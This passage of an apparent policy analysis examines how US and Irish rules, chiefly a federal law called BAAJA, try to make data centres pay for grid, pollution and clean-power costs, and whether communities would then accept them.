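The ban on extra retail costs is hard to enforce. BAAJA bars the state commission from assigning households any cost tied to a data centre, but PJM keeps no record of how much of a new line's cost is due to data centres. A commission that wanted to favour data centres could say that the line mostly replaced old equipment, and households would need an engineer to contradict it.

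Edwards describes a requirement, from a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, to report sales to data centres separately. This would help a consumer advocate compare what data centres pay per megawatt with what everyone else pays. According to the same fact sheet, states "could" use some of the revenue to reduce rates, but the choice is left to them. A utility may therefore collect the full charge in a state where little of it reaches household bills.

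Who gets the credit matters as much as its size. If a data centre in Virginia pays extra and its utility credits only its own customers, Virginians could be better off than if the data centre had never come, while Marylanders keep paying their share of the same line. If the credit follows the formula that spread the line's cost, Marylanders get back some of what they paid. Maryland's complaint to FERC is about this kind of cost, so FERC may have to decide who gets the credit in that case before it finishes the national rule.

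FERC's authority also varies by region. Its power over transmission prices is weak or absent in most of Texas and the Southeast, and it ordinarily does not set rates for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that supplies Memphis, or for most city-owned utilities and cooperatives. In those places, efforts to make data centres pay would have to rely mostly on the retail ban and the optional Floor.

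Energy Secretary Chris Wright has claimed that the law also requires a developer to supply its own power. Neither EconoTimes nor Goggin and colleagues describe such a requirement. They describe charges for the grid, which a developer could pay in full without adding a power plant.

### What the charges are worth

Goggin and colleagues estimate that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centres under the law, $35 billion more than under current policy. Heinrich's office says this would happen over the next decade. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, supported the research.

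The estimate implies that data centres would pay $20 billion for transmission without the law, so the law would raise their bill to 2.75 times that. In the invented example above, charging for both the upgrades and the older grid raises the bill to about 2.5 times. The $55 billion figure therefore looks like an estimate of what data centres would pay if FERC requires both charges. It also depends on how many data centres open and how much utilities spend on new lines. Goggin and colleagues published it on 2 November, before the Senate had passed the bill or FERC had written any rules.

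The extra $35 billion, spread over ten years and all the electricity that customers other than data centres buy, would lower prices by about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour. A home using 10,600 kilowatt-hours a year would save just under $10 annually. Homes in Virginia or Ohio might save several times as much, and homes in states with few data centres almost nothing.

PJM's market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centres. That is more than $7 billion a year in one region, about twice what the extra transmission charges would raise in the whole country. This cost reaches households through the auction price and is not assigned to them, so a rule about who bears assigned costs does not obviously cover it.

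This supports one of the sharpest criticisms of the law. A week before the Senate vote, J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University warned congressional staff in a memo, *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026), that the law would speed up data centres against voters' wishes "with little or no affordability benefit". A $10 saving is small, and it could disappear if the law speeds up construction enough in places that are short of power. Data centres' effect on capacity prices adds up to $118 a year to an average PJM bill. If faster permits raised that effect by 8%, the increase would cancel the average saving on transmission. The price cap makes such an increase unlikely while it lasts.

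The rest of the law could affect bills more. *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (2026), by Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues at the Rhodium Group, a research firm, models the main provisions together. It estimates that the average household would pay $41 to $66 less in 2035, after inflation, and that prices would be lower in at least 46 of the 48 states studied. Prices would fall by 3% to 4% in total, while easier construction of transmission lines, modelled separately, would cut bills by 1% to 2%. The remainder comes from cheaper gas pipelines, more secure permits for wind farms and the ban on shifting data centres' costs, but the published results do not show how much each contributes.

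Kolus and colleagues assume that the ban works, so their result is not evidence that FERC and fifty state commissions will enforce it. In their middle scenario, new pipelines let companies export more gas, which temporarily pushes up gas prices at home in the 2030s and raises electricity prices in some states. They also calculate the savings for a given number of data centres, so if Cha and Kircher are right that the law will bring more, the model leaves out the extra demand.

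### A bill to exempt many data centres

On the day Trump signed the law, the Senate passed a bill to narrow it. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, got it through by unanimous consent, meaning that no senator objected. Two documents opposing the bill give it different numbers. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (2026), by the climate blogger Brad Johnson, calls it S. 5848. *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), a draft letter to House leaders, calls it S. 5854 and says it passed "with no debate and no vote". As of 5 December the House had not voted. Its leaders had scheduled a vote, probably for 8 December, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

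The bill would not make data centres pay for grid upgrades if they mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services. There is a reasonable case for exempting a telephone exchange or a cable company's local hub, which uses little power and has nothing to do with AI, but the wording may be too broad. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation that opposed BAAJA, analysed an earlier version, which Johnson quotes. It thought the exemption could cover cloud services such as Microsoft Azure, the services that answer questions put to ChatGPT or Claude, and the facilities of the satellite network Starlink, though it said the effect was "not certain".

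If Earthjustice's reading is right, the law would still cover cryptocurrency mines and sites that mainly train AI models, but companies use many of the same chips for training and for answering users. An operator could train a model on a campus for a few months, then serve customers from the same campus and claim that this is its main use. To check, regulators would have to inspect the computing work, which FERC has no experience of doing. A size limit would avoid this problem and still protect telephone exchanges, since even a large exchange uses far less power than an AI campus.

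The same bill contains protections that some opponents of BAAJA wanted, so a member who votes against it because of the exemption also votes against those protections. FERC could make the builder of a transmission line restore the land afterwards and pay for any failure to do so, and developers would have to log their contacts with landowners.

The two-thirds requirement gives opponents a good chance of stopping the exemption. BAAJA won only 59% of the votes in the House. If everyone who voted against the law also voted against the exemption, it would fail, though some of them may see the two questions as unrelated.

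### Weaker and stronger bills

Congress considered several other ways of making data centres pay before it chose this one.

| Bill | Who it covers | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Data centres of 100 MW or more | States must consider making them pay for the plants and lines they need | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate |
| GRID Savings Act | Any customer of 150 MW or more | FERC regulates their connection to the grid | Not passed |
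| Power for the People Act | Data centres | Separate queues and separate rates | Not passed |
| BAAJA | AI data centres, software services, cryptocurrency mines | Higher transmission charges, guarantees and lasting liability | Became law |

The Ratepayer Protection Act had the strictest terms for data centres on paper, because its standard covered new power plants as well as lines (Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*). But a state could reject the standard, and one with a comparable policy could qualify for an exemption (E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*). Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat who wanted a stronger bill, told colleagues that "we are not doing what this moment demands of us" (E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners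 thought the bill would "largely reinforce" a change that states had already begun (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

The House passed the bill in September by 417 to 3 (Hale (2026), *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). Such a margin is easy to reach when a bill commits nobody to anything. Heinrich then blocked an attempt to pass it quickly in the Senate. At the end of the month a data-centre bill, apparently the same one, won a Senate vote by 57 to 43 but needed 60 votes to advance (Broadband Breakfast (2026), *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes*). Seven weeks later the Senate passed BAAJA, which Heinrich had helped to write and which binds utilities directly. Those who had held out for a stronger rule got one, but the bill also changed environmental review in ways that many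 of them disliked.

Heinrich's own GRID Savings Act would have gone further into the states' territory. It would have given FERC authority over how customers of 150 MW or more connect to the grid, according to the section-by-section summary from the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. FERC already regulates how power plants connect. Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge* explains that the bill would have treated very large users like power plants, which pay for the upgrades they need and post collateral to show that they are serious. This authority would have let FERC refuse service to a data centre that had not paid. BAAJA, as EconoTimes describes it, works through the utility instead.

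That difference matters because utilities have little reason to collect the money. Any extra revenue goes to other customers, so a utility gains nothing by charging more and may lose the project. FERC can fine a company more than $1 million a day for breaking its rules, but it would first have to notice that a utility had assigned too little of the cost to a data centre.

The Power for the People Act, led by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and, in the House, by Tonko, is stricter than the others. It would let grid operators put data centres in a separate queue and delay or deny their connection to keep the grid reliable, and it states that this is not "unduly discriminatory", which federal law forbids. The House version adds that data centres can raise transmission costs even when they connect only to local wires. Together these two findings answer the objections that FERC has since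 raised against a plan to protect PJM's customers.

### FERC and the grid operators

Wright had wanted FERC to act without waiting for Congress. In October 2025 he directed it to speed up the connection of large customers, arguing that those connected to interstate transmission were "squarely within the Commission's jurisdiction". FERC had previously left such connections to states and utilities.

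FERC responded in June 2026 with "show cause" orders to the regional grid operators. In such an order, FERC tells an operator that its rules appear unfair or inadequate, and the operator must either defend them or propose better ones. The orders did not go as far as the administration wanted, but they put the operators on a "short leash", in the words of Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems, adding, "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

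Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that FERC's order to PJM did not address who pays for the wider network upgrades that data centres require, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026). They had a point, because FERC asked about connection, while most of the billions in the Maryland complaint are for lines far from any one data centre. BAAJA has since directed FERC to address who pays for the wider upgrades.

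PJM's response included a plan to cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. The plan targeted capacity costs, which BAAJA hardly affects. If PJM could switch off a data centre during a shortage, it would not need to buy as much capacity for that customer, and the auction price could fall for everyone. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because the cuts intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

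The rejection shows how hard it is to protect households when federal and state powers are divided as they are now. FERC oversees the capacity price, but the states decide who loses power, and that decision is one of the most direct ways to reduce data centres' effect on the price. Each of PJM's thirteen states could require its data centres to accept being cut off, as Texas does. But a state that did so alone would lose investment, while the other twelve also got the lower price.

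A few days earlier the Department of Energy, in a rare filing at FERC, had asked PJM to track whether each large project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department argued that this would help to charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them. The tracking could also improve PJM's forecasts. The administration wants data centres built quickly, but here it was pressing a grid operator to protect households from their costs.

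### The Environmental Protection Agency

The federal government has more power over air pollution than over retail prices, but it has shown less interest in using that power. The EPA sets the national standards behind state air permits and can take polluters to court, so a weak state permit doesn't rule out federal action.

In one case the EPA has given up part of that power. Its new guidance exempts power plants that serve data centres from the Acid Rain Program on the grounds that they do not sell electricity to the public and so are not utilities, according to Engadget's *The Trump administration is exempting data centers from pollution laws*. The programme, created by Congress in 1990, is the best-known federal example of making power plants pay for pollution. It requires a plant to hold a tradable allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Most data-centre plants burn gas,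 which contains very little sulphur, so they would have needed almost no allowances.

The greater loss may be emissions data. Plants in the programme generally have to measure their emissions continuously, including nitrogen oxides, and report them to the EPA. Estimates for Southaven's temporary turbines differ by a factor of four, which shows how uncertain emissions can be without such measurements. A charge for nitrogen oxides, a fine or a lawsuit all need these measurements, and each new plant outside the programme will have them only if its state requires them.

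The federal record is worse in Southaven, where the Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's lawsuit. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a polluter when the government does not, and so far this is how federal law has been used against xAI. A bill called the "Protect American AI Act" would have exempted data centres from major environmental laws and limited the public's ability to sue, according to Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition*. Earthjustice and its allies campaigned against the bill, so it is not a neutral source, but its account fits the government's position in Southaven.

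Mississippi has little reason to charge for pollution deaths in other states, and a national charge would solve that problem. But Congress would have to pass it, since BAAJA puts no price on emissions. To collect it, the EPA would need the measurements it has just stopped requiring.

### Would federal rules override local ones?

Opponents of data centres worry that a federal rule would replace the stronger protections some states and towns have won. So far the evidence for this is stronger for power lines than for data centres. A high-voltage line now needs approval from every state it crosses and can take up to 17 years to permit, according to Evergreen Action. *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the bill gives federal regulators more power against states that block lines. A farmer whose county has banned data centres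 may still have to accept a line that serves one in the next state.

Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, told DiGangi that the parts of the law about sharing costs were the most important, because he hoped they would replace finger-pointing with cooperation. States often resist a transmission line because their residents would pay for it and others would use it. Dividing the cost more fairly could remove some of the reasons for blocking lines, and then FERC would rarely need its new power.

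Town boards keep their authority over land, and even the projects that Trump's 2025 order favours need state permits for air, water and wetlands, as the law firm Allen Matkins points out. Saline Township's board would have had the same power over its 575 acres if BAAJA had been in force in September 2025. BAAJA's technical help for communities might have been useful to the board, since it voted in September on a plan it had received in July.

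A federal rule on costs can set a minimum and let states go further, as the Clean Air Act generally does with pollution limits for power plants. The name "Ratepayer Protection Floor" suggests the same approach. A federal minimum would stop companies from using competition between states to push terms below that level, and would leave Ohio or Virginia free to ask for more. But a company could still use a weak federal standard as an argument against a strict state one.

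A mistake in a uniform federal rule, such as exempting cloud services, would also affect all fifty states at once. Three days before the signing, Severin Borenstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the Energy Institute Blog's *Protecting Ratepayers from Data Centers Is, Well, Complicated* (2026) that "pay your own way" is not a simple solution. States have tried different minimum payments, exit fees and guarantees, and regulators can compare the results. A single national formula would give them less to compare, though FERC could allow regions to meet the law in different ways.

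### Who will write the rules

The people who write the first rules will probably matter more than the text of the law. FERC has roughly 1,500 staff, who also oversee gas pipelines, hydroelectric dams and power markets. BAAJA adds new work on transmission permits as well as data centres. According to *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* (McCarthy, 2026), the main question for the commission is how to prioritise this work. The deadline for the cost rules gives them some priority. Auditing what thousands of utilities charge has no comparable deadline, and busy agencies tend to postpone such tasks.

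Trump's appointees will run the agencies until January 2029. Since February 2025 an executive order has required independent commissions such as FERC to send their significant rules to the White House for review. An administration that wants data centres built quickly could accept a narrow definition of which customers are covered or a small guarantee, and few voters would hear of it.

FERC's conduct in 2026 gives some reason to expect more. In June it declined to go as far as Wright wanted, and in October it rejected PJM's plan on legal grounds unrelated to speed. The administration has also promised voters that data centres will not raise their bills, and the Department of Energy has argued on behalf of households at FERC. Trump has made no such promise about nitrogen oxides. For the next two years, federal agencies are therefore much more likely to make data centres pay for the grid than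 for air pollution.

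## Can data centres be made to run on new clean power?

A data centre can pay every grid charge in BAAJA and still run entirely on gas, because the charges are for using power lines, whatever fuel the electricity comes from. Since December 2025, Ireland has gone further by requiring new data centres to match 80% of their yearly electricity use with new Irish renewable power. But they have six years to do so, and they must provide a power plant or storage from the start, which will often mean a gas plant.

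### What "clean power" can mean

When a company announces that its data centres run on clean power, it usually means *annual matching*, which is buying as much clean electricity over a year as they use. A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours (millions of kilowatt-hours) a year. A 400 MW solar farm that averages 25% of its maximum output generates the same amount, so by this measure the data centre can be fully solar. But on a day with 12 hours of sun, the panels directly supply only about 45% of the electricity it uses. Around midday most of their output goes to other customers, and at night the data centre runs on whatever other power plants are available on the grid.

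*Additionality* is the requirement that the clean power come from plants that would not otherwise exist. If a company buys the output of a ten-year-old solar farm, the grid gains no new supply, and the farm's previous customers get their power from somewhere else. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of data centres' on-site power by the tracking firm Cleanview, reports that Meta has a deal for 2.1 GW from existing nuclear plants. Unless the deal keeps open a plant that would have closed, or pays to enlarge one, it does little to meet new demand.

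*Hourly matching* requires clean power generated in the same hour as the data centre uses it. In the solar example, the company would need about 1,300 megawatt-hours (MWh) of batteries to carry the midday surplus through the night. That is realistic, since one Utah project plans 1,100 MWh. But running for a week without sun would take 16,800 MWh, about 13 times as much, and most of those batteries would sit idle for the rest of the year. Requiring 80% or 90% hourly matching would therefore cost much less than requiring 100%.

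| Requirement | What the 100 MW data centre has to buy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | 876 GWh a year from any clean plant | Perhaps no new clean power, and gas at night |
| Annual matching from new plants | 876 GWh a year, for example from a new 400 MW solar farm | Gas at night |
| Hourly matching from new plants | The same farm and about 1,300 MWh of batteries, with more for cloudy weeks | Higher cost |

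The added benefit of hourly matching depends on the grid. Where gas plants run at midday, the solar farm's surplus lets them burn less, which roughly offsets the gas burned for the data centre at night. Where solar farms already produce more at midday than the grid can use, the surplus offsets nothing. Additionality matters on both kinds of grid, so a government that could impose only one of the two conditions should usually choose additionality.

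### Why "bring your own power" usually means gas

The new power that companies promised in the White House pledge does not have to be clean, and developers in a hurry choose gas. Thomas reports that a data centre in northern Virginia can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install a trailer-mounted 35 MW gas turbine in 14 days.

Developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre brings in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt, so a 100 MW site would earn about $1.1 billion. If clean power cost $20 more per MWh than gas, the site would pay an extra $17.5 million a year, which is less than six days' revenue. A developer could easily afford that if clean power arrived as quickly as gas, but might well turn down even free clean power if it arrived a year later.

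Thomas found 59 US data centres whose developers plan to generate their own power, with about 90 GW of combined capacity. Developers announced 92% of that capacity after the start of 2025. S&P Global (2026) found that more than 80% of announced on-site generation would rely on natural gas.

| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW | 60.0% |
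| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW | 36.6% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW | 2.2% |

Three-quarters of the operating capacity belongs to xAI's sites in and around Memphis. Thomas expects about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. In Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, he forecasts 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, or 6% to 15% of what developers have proposed. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline that would have supplied one of OpenAI's largest sites, and a Microsoft supplier in New Jersey has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant. Fermi America describes its huge Texas project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months because the project had no tenant.

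The research firm BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide in March, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States, and about 7.5 GW under construction, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Thomas's figure of 1.1 GW under construction is much lower, but it covers only the power plants. He also counts 7.8 GW planned for sites where work on the data centre has begun, which is close to BloombergNEF's 7.5 GW.

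BloombergNEF estimates that 99 proposed gas plants for data centres would emit about 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if developers built them all (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). Building a quarter of them would still raise US power sector emissions by about 5%.

Developers often promise to add clean power later. Project Jupiter, the New Mexico site that lost its pipeline, has committed to 500 MW of renewables by 2028 and another 500 MW by 2032. If those plants averaged 30% of their maximum output, they would generate about an eighth of what the site's own 2,450 MW plant could. Local opposition led the developers to replace that plant's planned turbines with fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. But the fuel cells will still run on gas and emit carbon dioxide, so the change helped the neighbours much more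 than the climate.

Some states have made it easier for data centres to use gas. A 2025 law in New Mexico lets operators of on-site power systems bypass the state's renewable requirements, and Ohio now approves on-site plants in 45 days without public notice or a hearing. Ohio leads the country in on-site capacity under construction. Thomas attributes this partly to AEP Ohio's minimum payments, which supports the worry that strict tariffs push data centres off the grid. But AEP Ohio had refused new connections for more than two years, and that delay may have mattered more than the price.

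There are quick alternatives to gas. Cleanview reported in February that Google was building large data centres quickly without on-site gas, although developers plan gas plants at some of its other sites, including one of 933 MW in Texas. In March Michigan's regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of batteries to help DTE supply an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global. This is apparently the one in Saline Township, which has a 1,383 MW power contract. Batteries only store power from whatever plants are running, but they can cover peak demand without a new gas plant.

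### Minnesota's rules for utilities

Minnesota puts its clean-power requirements on utilities rather than data centres. HF 16, a 2025 law, requires every public utility to offer its business customers an optional clean-energy tariff, according to the Minnesota House's summary. The utility must also show how serving very large customers will not interfere with meeting the state's existing renewable and carbon-free standards, which rise to 100% carbon-free electricity by 2040.

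A clean electricity standard, which requires utilities to get a set share of their power from carbon-free plants, can produce new clean power without any rule on the data centre itself. If the required share is 80% and a data centre adds 2 million MWh a year to a utility's sales, the utility needs another 1.6 million MWh of carbon-free power. Some of that may come from existing plants, so the standard is weaker than a requirement for new ones, but it gets stricter as the required share rises.

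The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission has applied the law to Xcel Energy, the state's largest utility. For each new very large customer, generally one of 100 MW or more, Xcel must show that the electricity will meet the state's benchmarks. The commission has until 15 December 2026 to define this class of customer for every public utility, so the law has little track record yet. The law also lets utilities with fewer than 200,000 customers leave sales to large data centres out of the calculation for the state's solar standard.

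HF 16 also charges large data centres a yearly fee, which pays for insulation and energy upgrades in low-income homes. The fee starts at $2 million for a 100 MW site and is capped at $5 million, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Qualified Large-Scale Data Center Fee*. That is $20,000 per megawatt for a 100 MW site and no more than $5,000 per megawatt for a 1 GW site. Even the higher rate is less than a day's revenue per megawatt on Thomas's estimate, so the fee compensates some households but will not change how any company gets its power.

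An Illinois bill would instead give a faster grid connection to data centres that meet their demand with clean power or cut their use when the grid is short, according to NCEL's *Data Centers*, a guide for state legislators. The bill would also let utilities in an emergency cut off data centres that bring no power of their own before homes. Connecting even a few weeks sooner would be worth more to a developer than almost any subsidy on the price of power.

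### Ireland's conditions

Data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and 97% of the country's data centres are in Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to connect a data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. According to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the regulator did not call this a moratorium, but it had the same effect. In 2022 the grid operator, EirGrid, said new data centres in Dublin would have to wait until 2028, RTÉ reported.

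The CRU replaced those restrictions on 12 December 2025 with conditions that depend on the size of the grid connection, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is roughly equal to one megawatt.

| Grid connection | Power plant or storage | Renewable power |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | On site, enough to cover the whole connection | 80% of annual use |
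| 10 MVA or more | On site or nearby, enough to cover the whole connection, and selling into the wholesale market | 80% of annual use |

The additionality test is strict. The renewable plants must be new, be in the Republic of Ireland, and have received no support from the state's renewable subsidy schemes. An old wind farm counts only if its owner has completely replaced it. A data centre can build the plants itself or contract with someone who does. If it falls short, the grid operator can shrink its connection or make it interruptible, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The rule is weaker on timing because it measures compliance yearly rather than hourly.

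In an example from EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026), a 30 MVA data centre running at 80% of its connection uses 210 GWh a year and must buy 80% of that, or 168 GWh, as renewable power. That takes about 55 MW of wind turbines. But EirGrid cannot count on wind during a shortage, so it credits those 55 MW as only 3.1 MW of dependable capacity. The data centre must cover the other 26.9 MW with plants or storage that can run on demand. It would need about 31 MW of gas turbines to do so, because they are not always available either.

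The dependable plant has to be working before the data centre opens, but the renewables can arrive up to six years later. If a data centre bought no renewable power for those six years, it would leave as much electricity unmatched as the permanent 20% allowance would in 30 years. Adding renewables steadily over the six years would leave less unmatched, but still a large amount.

In April 2026, three environmental groups sued the Irish energy regulator over this decision. ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) sets out their argument that the decision would let data centres run on fossil fuels for six years, and that the 80% excludes backup generation. The groups are right about the effect on emissions, because gas plants are likely to supply most of the extra demand until a data centre's renewables are running, although a data centre on the grid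 uses the same mixture of power as everyone else.

The regulator had considered requiring data centres to eliminate their emissions but decided that Ireland's climate law did not give it that power. Its lawyers told the High Court in November that its main role is to protect the security of the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). Fred Logue, a planning lawyer, argues that a Supreme Court ruling now requires the state to refuse anything clearly inconsistent with its carbon budgets (TechCentral.ie's *Even when it's not about data centres, it's about data centres*).

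The rule will apply to few data centres for years, whatever the court decides. EirGrid's *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) estimates that 150 to 300 MW of new data centres could connect around Galway, Limerick and Cork, probably not before the mid-2030s. It considers Dublin full, partly because of the gas plant that the rule requires a new data centre to bring. Every conventional generator increases the surge of current when a line fails, and Dublin's circuit breakers are already close to the most they can interrupt.

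Ireland has already contracted 2 GW of data centres under earlier rules that did not include the 80% requirement. EirGrid forecasts that data centres will use 31% of the country's electricity by 2034, based on demand already under contract. The regulator has also had to plan for more gas. Its analysis found that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as 2.6 million homes, which is more homes than the country has. The regulator plans to offer data centres cheaper gas if they accept interruptions, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas* (2026).

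### Cost, delay, power lines and projects that move

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring AI data centres to run on new clean power. If hourly matching added $50 per MWh, a hypothetical but substantial premium, a 100 MW site would pay $44 million a year, or about 15 days' revenue. The cost would be a larger share of profit. Ordinary data centres that store files also earn much less per megawatt than those full of AI chips, so a rule written for AI companies could be too costly for others.

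Delay is a much stronger objection, and a charge on emissions would not overcome it. A small gas turbine emits roughly half a ton of carbon dioxide per MWh, so a 100 MW data centre running on gas would emit about 440,000 tons a year. At $20 a ton, it would owe about $9 million, or three days' revenue. Even if only a fifth of its revenue were profit, the charge would have to reach about $500 a ton before waiting a year for clean power became more profitable than opening on gas. A government that wants clean power from the first day would have to require it and accept that some data centres would open later. Ireland instead gives data centres six years to meet its clean power requirement, which avoids most of the delay but allows emissions in the meantime.

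New clean plants also need power lines. When the Irish grid cannot carry all the wind power available, the operator tells some wind farms to produce less. EirGrid calculates that if this wasted 30% of a wind farm's output, the data centre in its example would need 78 MW of turbines instead of 55. In the United States, according to Cleanview, developers cancelled 266 GW of power projects in 2025, 93% of it clean energy. Data centres required to buy new clean power could give some of those projects a customer, but a contract does not help a solar farm that cannot connect to the grid. If lines stay scarce, the data centres' clean projects might take connections that other clean projects would have used, and the rule would add less clean power than it appears to.

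Projects can also move to places without a clean-power rule. Five states account for 83% of proposed on-site capacity, and Thomas links their lead to nearby gas and permissive regulation. If only one state required clean power, it would lose investment, while nearly all the climate benefit would go to people elsewhere. If the project opened on gas in another state instead, there would be no climate benefit. This is a stronger argument for a national rule than the argument about electricity bills, because a state can protect its own households from higher bills.

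Ireland's experience is not good evidence that clean-power rules drive companies away. EirGrid found developers interested in another 6 GW of data centres, at least 20 times what it thinks could connect under the new policy. The industry's complaint in October was about grid delays, which it said deter developers from investing (The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026)). But expressing interest doesn't commit developers to building, and nobody will know how many accept the renewable condition until the grid has room for them.

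### Does BAAJA help clean power or gas?

Supporters of BAAJA argue that data centres build gas plants because the grid cannot deliver cleaner power in time. Evergreen Action says a gas pipeline takes less than three years to permit, while a high-voltage line takes up to 17. The group says the country needs about 5,000 miles of new high-voltage lines a year to clean up its power supply, but built only about 300 in 2024. By this reasoning, faster permits help clean power most because power lines face the longest delays. Environmentalists who oppose the law expect it to speed up pipelines and gas plants too.

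The two sides may both be right, but about different decades. If the law halved both permitting times, the slowest power line would save eight and a half years and a pipeline only a year and a half, but the pipeline would still be ready seven years earlier. A developer choosing a power supply in 2027 would still choose gas, while one planning for the late 2030s could have a real alternative.

Gas power is also limited more by turbine supply than by permits. Buyers of the largest and most efficient gas turbines may have to wait until the early 2030s for delivery, and no permitting law can shorten that wait. Developers avoid it by using smaller engines that burn more fuel for the same power. The temporary rise in gas prices that Kolus and colleagues project for the 2030s would also make gas power less attractive.

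Gas plants that developers build while they wait for a grid connection could stay open long after they get one. Meta's data centre in El Paso, Texas, will use a 366 MW gas plant off the grid for its first five years. The local utility will then probably seek to connect the plant to its network. New lines could then bring in wind and solar power, which has no fuel cost and would often be cheaper than power from the gas plant. The plant would run less, but the owner would have little reason to close it.

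New power lines will carry electricity from gas plants as well as wind farms, so how much they cut emissions depends partly on what customers have to buy. BAAJA's terms, as EconoTimes and Goggin and colleagues describe them, do not require data centres to buy clean power. If Congress added Ireland's requirement for new renewables, even with a long deadline, wind and solar developers would have guaranteed customers for the power those lines could carry.

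## Would communities accept data centres that paid their full costs?

Charges for the grid, limits on exhaust and a requirement for new clean power could cover most of the costs a data centre imposes on other people. Some residents would then accept a data centre nearby, but money does not address several of the most common objections, and a sizeable minority might refuse any realistic payment. The evidence comes mostly from polls, because few if any towns have voted on a project with a full set of binding payments.

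Trump gave the political case for making data centres pay when he announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March. "Data centers need some PR help," he said, because people think their electricity prices will go up. *How to Rebrand Data Centers*, a newsletter article, calls ratepayer protection both a necessary policy on its merits and a way to soften local resistance. A company should arguably pay for a power line it needs even if that changes nobody's mind, but residents might still block projects that add nothing to their bills.

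### Which objections money can answer

For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people in March 2026 for their main environmental concern about data centres. More than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use, 12% groundwater contamination and 5% noise. Utilities can charge for electricity and water, the main concerns of over 70% of respondents, but payment may not resolve those concerns. Someone who worries about electricity use may be thinking of blackouts or gas plants as well as bills. The question also covered only environmental concerns.

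People care about their bills. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a poll in which opposition rose to almost 60% when the question included a hypothetical $50 cost increase. It is harder to tell how much opposition would remain without that increase. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how a large data centre in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it. People who expected a data centre to lower prices were 36 percentage points likelier to support one than those who expected it to raise them. That gap fell by about half when Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, controlled for people's other beliefs. After that adjustment, the expected effect on quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, according to the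 Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

The quality-of-life result is weaker than it looks, because it may partly reflect existing opposition. People who already dislike data centres will probably say that one would make life worse. The price gap is also uncertain, since only 8% of the sample, about 80 people, expected lower prices. Still, the survey gives some reason to think that many people who complain about bills have other objections that lower bills wouldn't remove.

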